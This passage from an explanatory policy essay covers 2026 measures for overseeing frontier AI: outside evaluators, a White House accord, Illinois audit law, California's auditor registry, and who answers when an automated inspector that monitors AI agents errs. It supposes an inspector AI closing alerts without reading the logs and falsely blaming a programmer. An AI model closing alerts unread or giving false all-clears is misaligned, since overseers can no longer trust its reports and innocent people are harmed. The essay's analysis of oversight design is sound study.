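On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the company committed to embedded outside evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that Altman pledged to match this at OpenAI. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes the accord as a form of self-policing.

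The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an independent audit every year. Neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law does so, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Measure | Legally binding? | Timing | Does it reach automated inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | No | Announced in September 2026 | It could, if evaluators may test the monitoring |
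| White House accord | No | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Probably, as one of a company's internal controls |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for large developers | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Indirectly, if the developer's safety framework relies on it |
| California AB 1405 | Yes, for auditors it covers | Registry due by 1 January 2029 under the June 2026 text | It regulates the auditor, not the inspector |

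The Illinois audit applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A company that qualifies later has 90 days to comply. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets the unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Since the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement falls short of the independence that Brundage and colleagues want at AAL-3.

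The Act's audit requirements don't mention automated inspection, but they do require the auditor to check whether the developer has followed its published safety framework. That framework has to cover how the developer identifies serious incidents and manages the risk of a model getting round oversight. The auditor can test a promise that an inspector reads every agent's transcript, but has much less to test if the developer promises only "appropriate monitoring", so the law gives developers a reason to be vague.

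The audit may also leave out incident reporting. The Act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", which covers safety frameworks, but the duty to report incidents to the state is in a different section. On a literal reading, an auditor could approve a developer without checking whether it had filed its incident reports. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reads the audit more broadly, as covering the Act's obligations in general. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest developer covered.

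California has chosen to regulate AI auditors before requiring audits. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry and independence standards for AI auditors, and SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can verify compliance with state law. An early version of AB 1405, summarised by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, defined an AI auditor as a person, partnership or corporation. Under that definition, a company could use an inspector AI to gather evidence, but the inspector AI couldn't be the auditor.

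Employees may notice a failing inspector before any auditor does. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. An engineer who knew that the inspector was closing alerts without reading the logs could use this process if the law covered their job. The law protects staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, which might exclude someone who only maintains the logging software.

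### When the inspector is wrong

Suppose the inspector had closed the alert on the spending run, and patients' records later appeared online. The inspector has no money or legal standing, so a person or an organisation has to answer for the mistake, and which one depends on the cause. The agent's operator is responsible for giving the inspector adequate records and written limits. A vendor should answer for a product that fails to do what its contract promises, but if it advertised 90% recall, it hasn't broken that promise by missing one incident in ten. The operator accepted that risk when it bought the product and should have planned for it.

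When a company gives a reviewer more alerts than one person can check properly, the manager who set the workload should be responsible for mistaken closures, though the company may be tempted to blame whoever approved them. At 20 minutes an alert, a person can review 24 in an eight-hour shift. If the company sends that person 200, each gets less than two and a half minutes, and a signature on the closure is little evidence that the alert was properly checked. Signatures are more useful when the signer has time and authority. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the audit, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that a similar rule improved results in financial auditing.

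The victim may have trouble getting compensation. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois and New York laws expressly bar private lawsuits under them, so the statistics office would have to rely on some other law, such as negligence. Illinois does prohibit materially false statements about a developer's compliance with its safety framework, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that repeated its inspector's mistaken all-clear might qualify for that exemption. It would have a much weaker case if it had already found, through its own blind rechecks, that the inspector was closing real incidents.

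A false accusation can harm an individual as much as a missed incident harms an organisation. For example, the statistics office might run its own inspector, which can read only the office's logs. If the logs show the account "moss" logging in from an unfamiliar address and taking a restricted file, the inspector might report that Moss, a programmer, stole patients' records. But Moss's only mistake was to leave a password on a public page, where someone else found it. If the report reaches an employer or the police, a later correction may not undo the damage.

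The inspector should therefore name the account but not say who used it until an investigator has evidence from outside the log. Someone should also ask Moss for an explanation before the report leaves the security team, unless there is good reason to think a warning would let a thief destroy evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose giving audited companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. An accused person needs that protection more than a company does. If the accusation proves false, the office should send the correction to everyone who received the original report, so it needs to keep a list of recipients.
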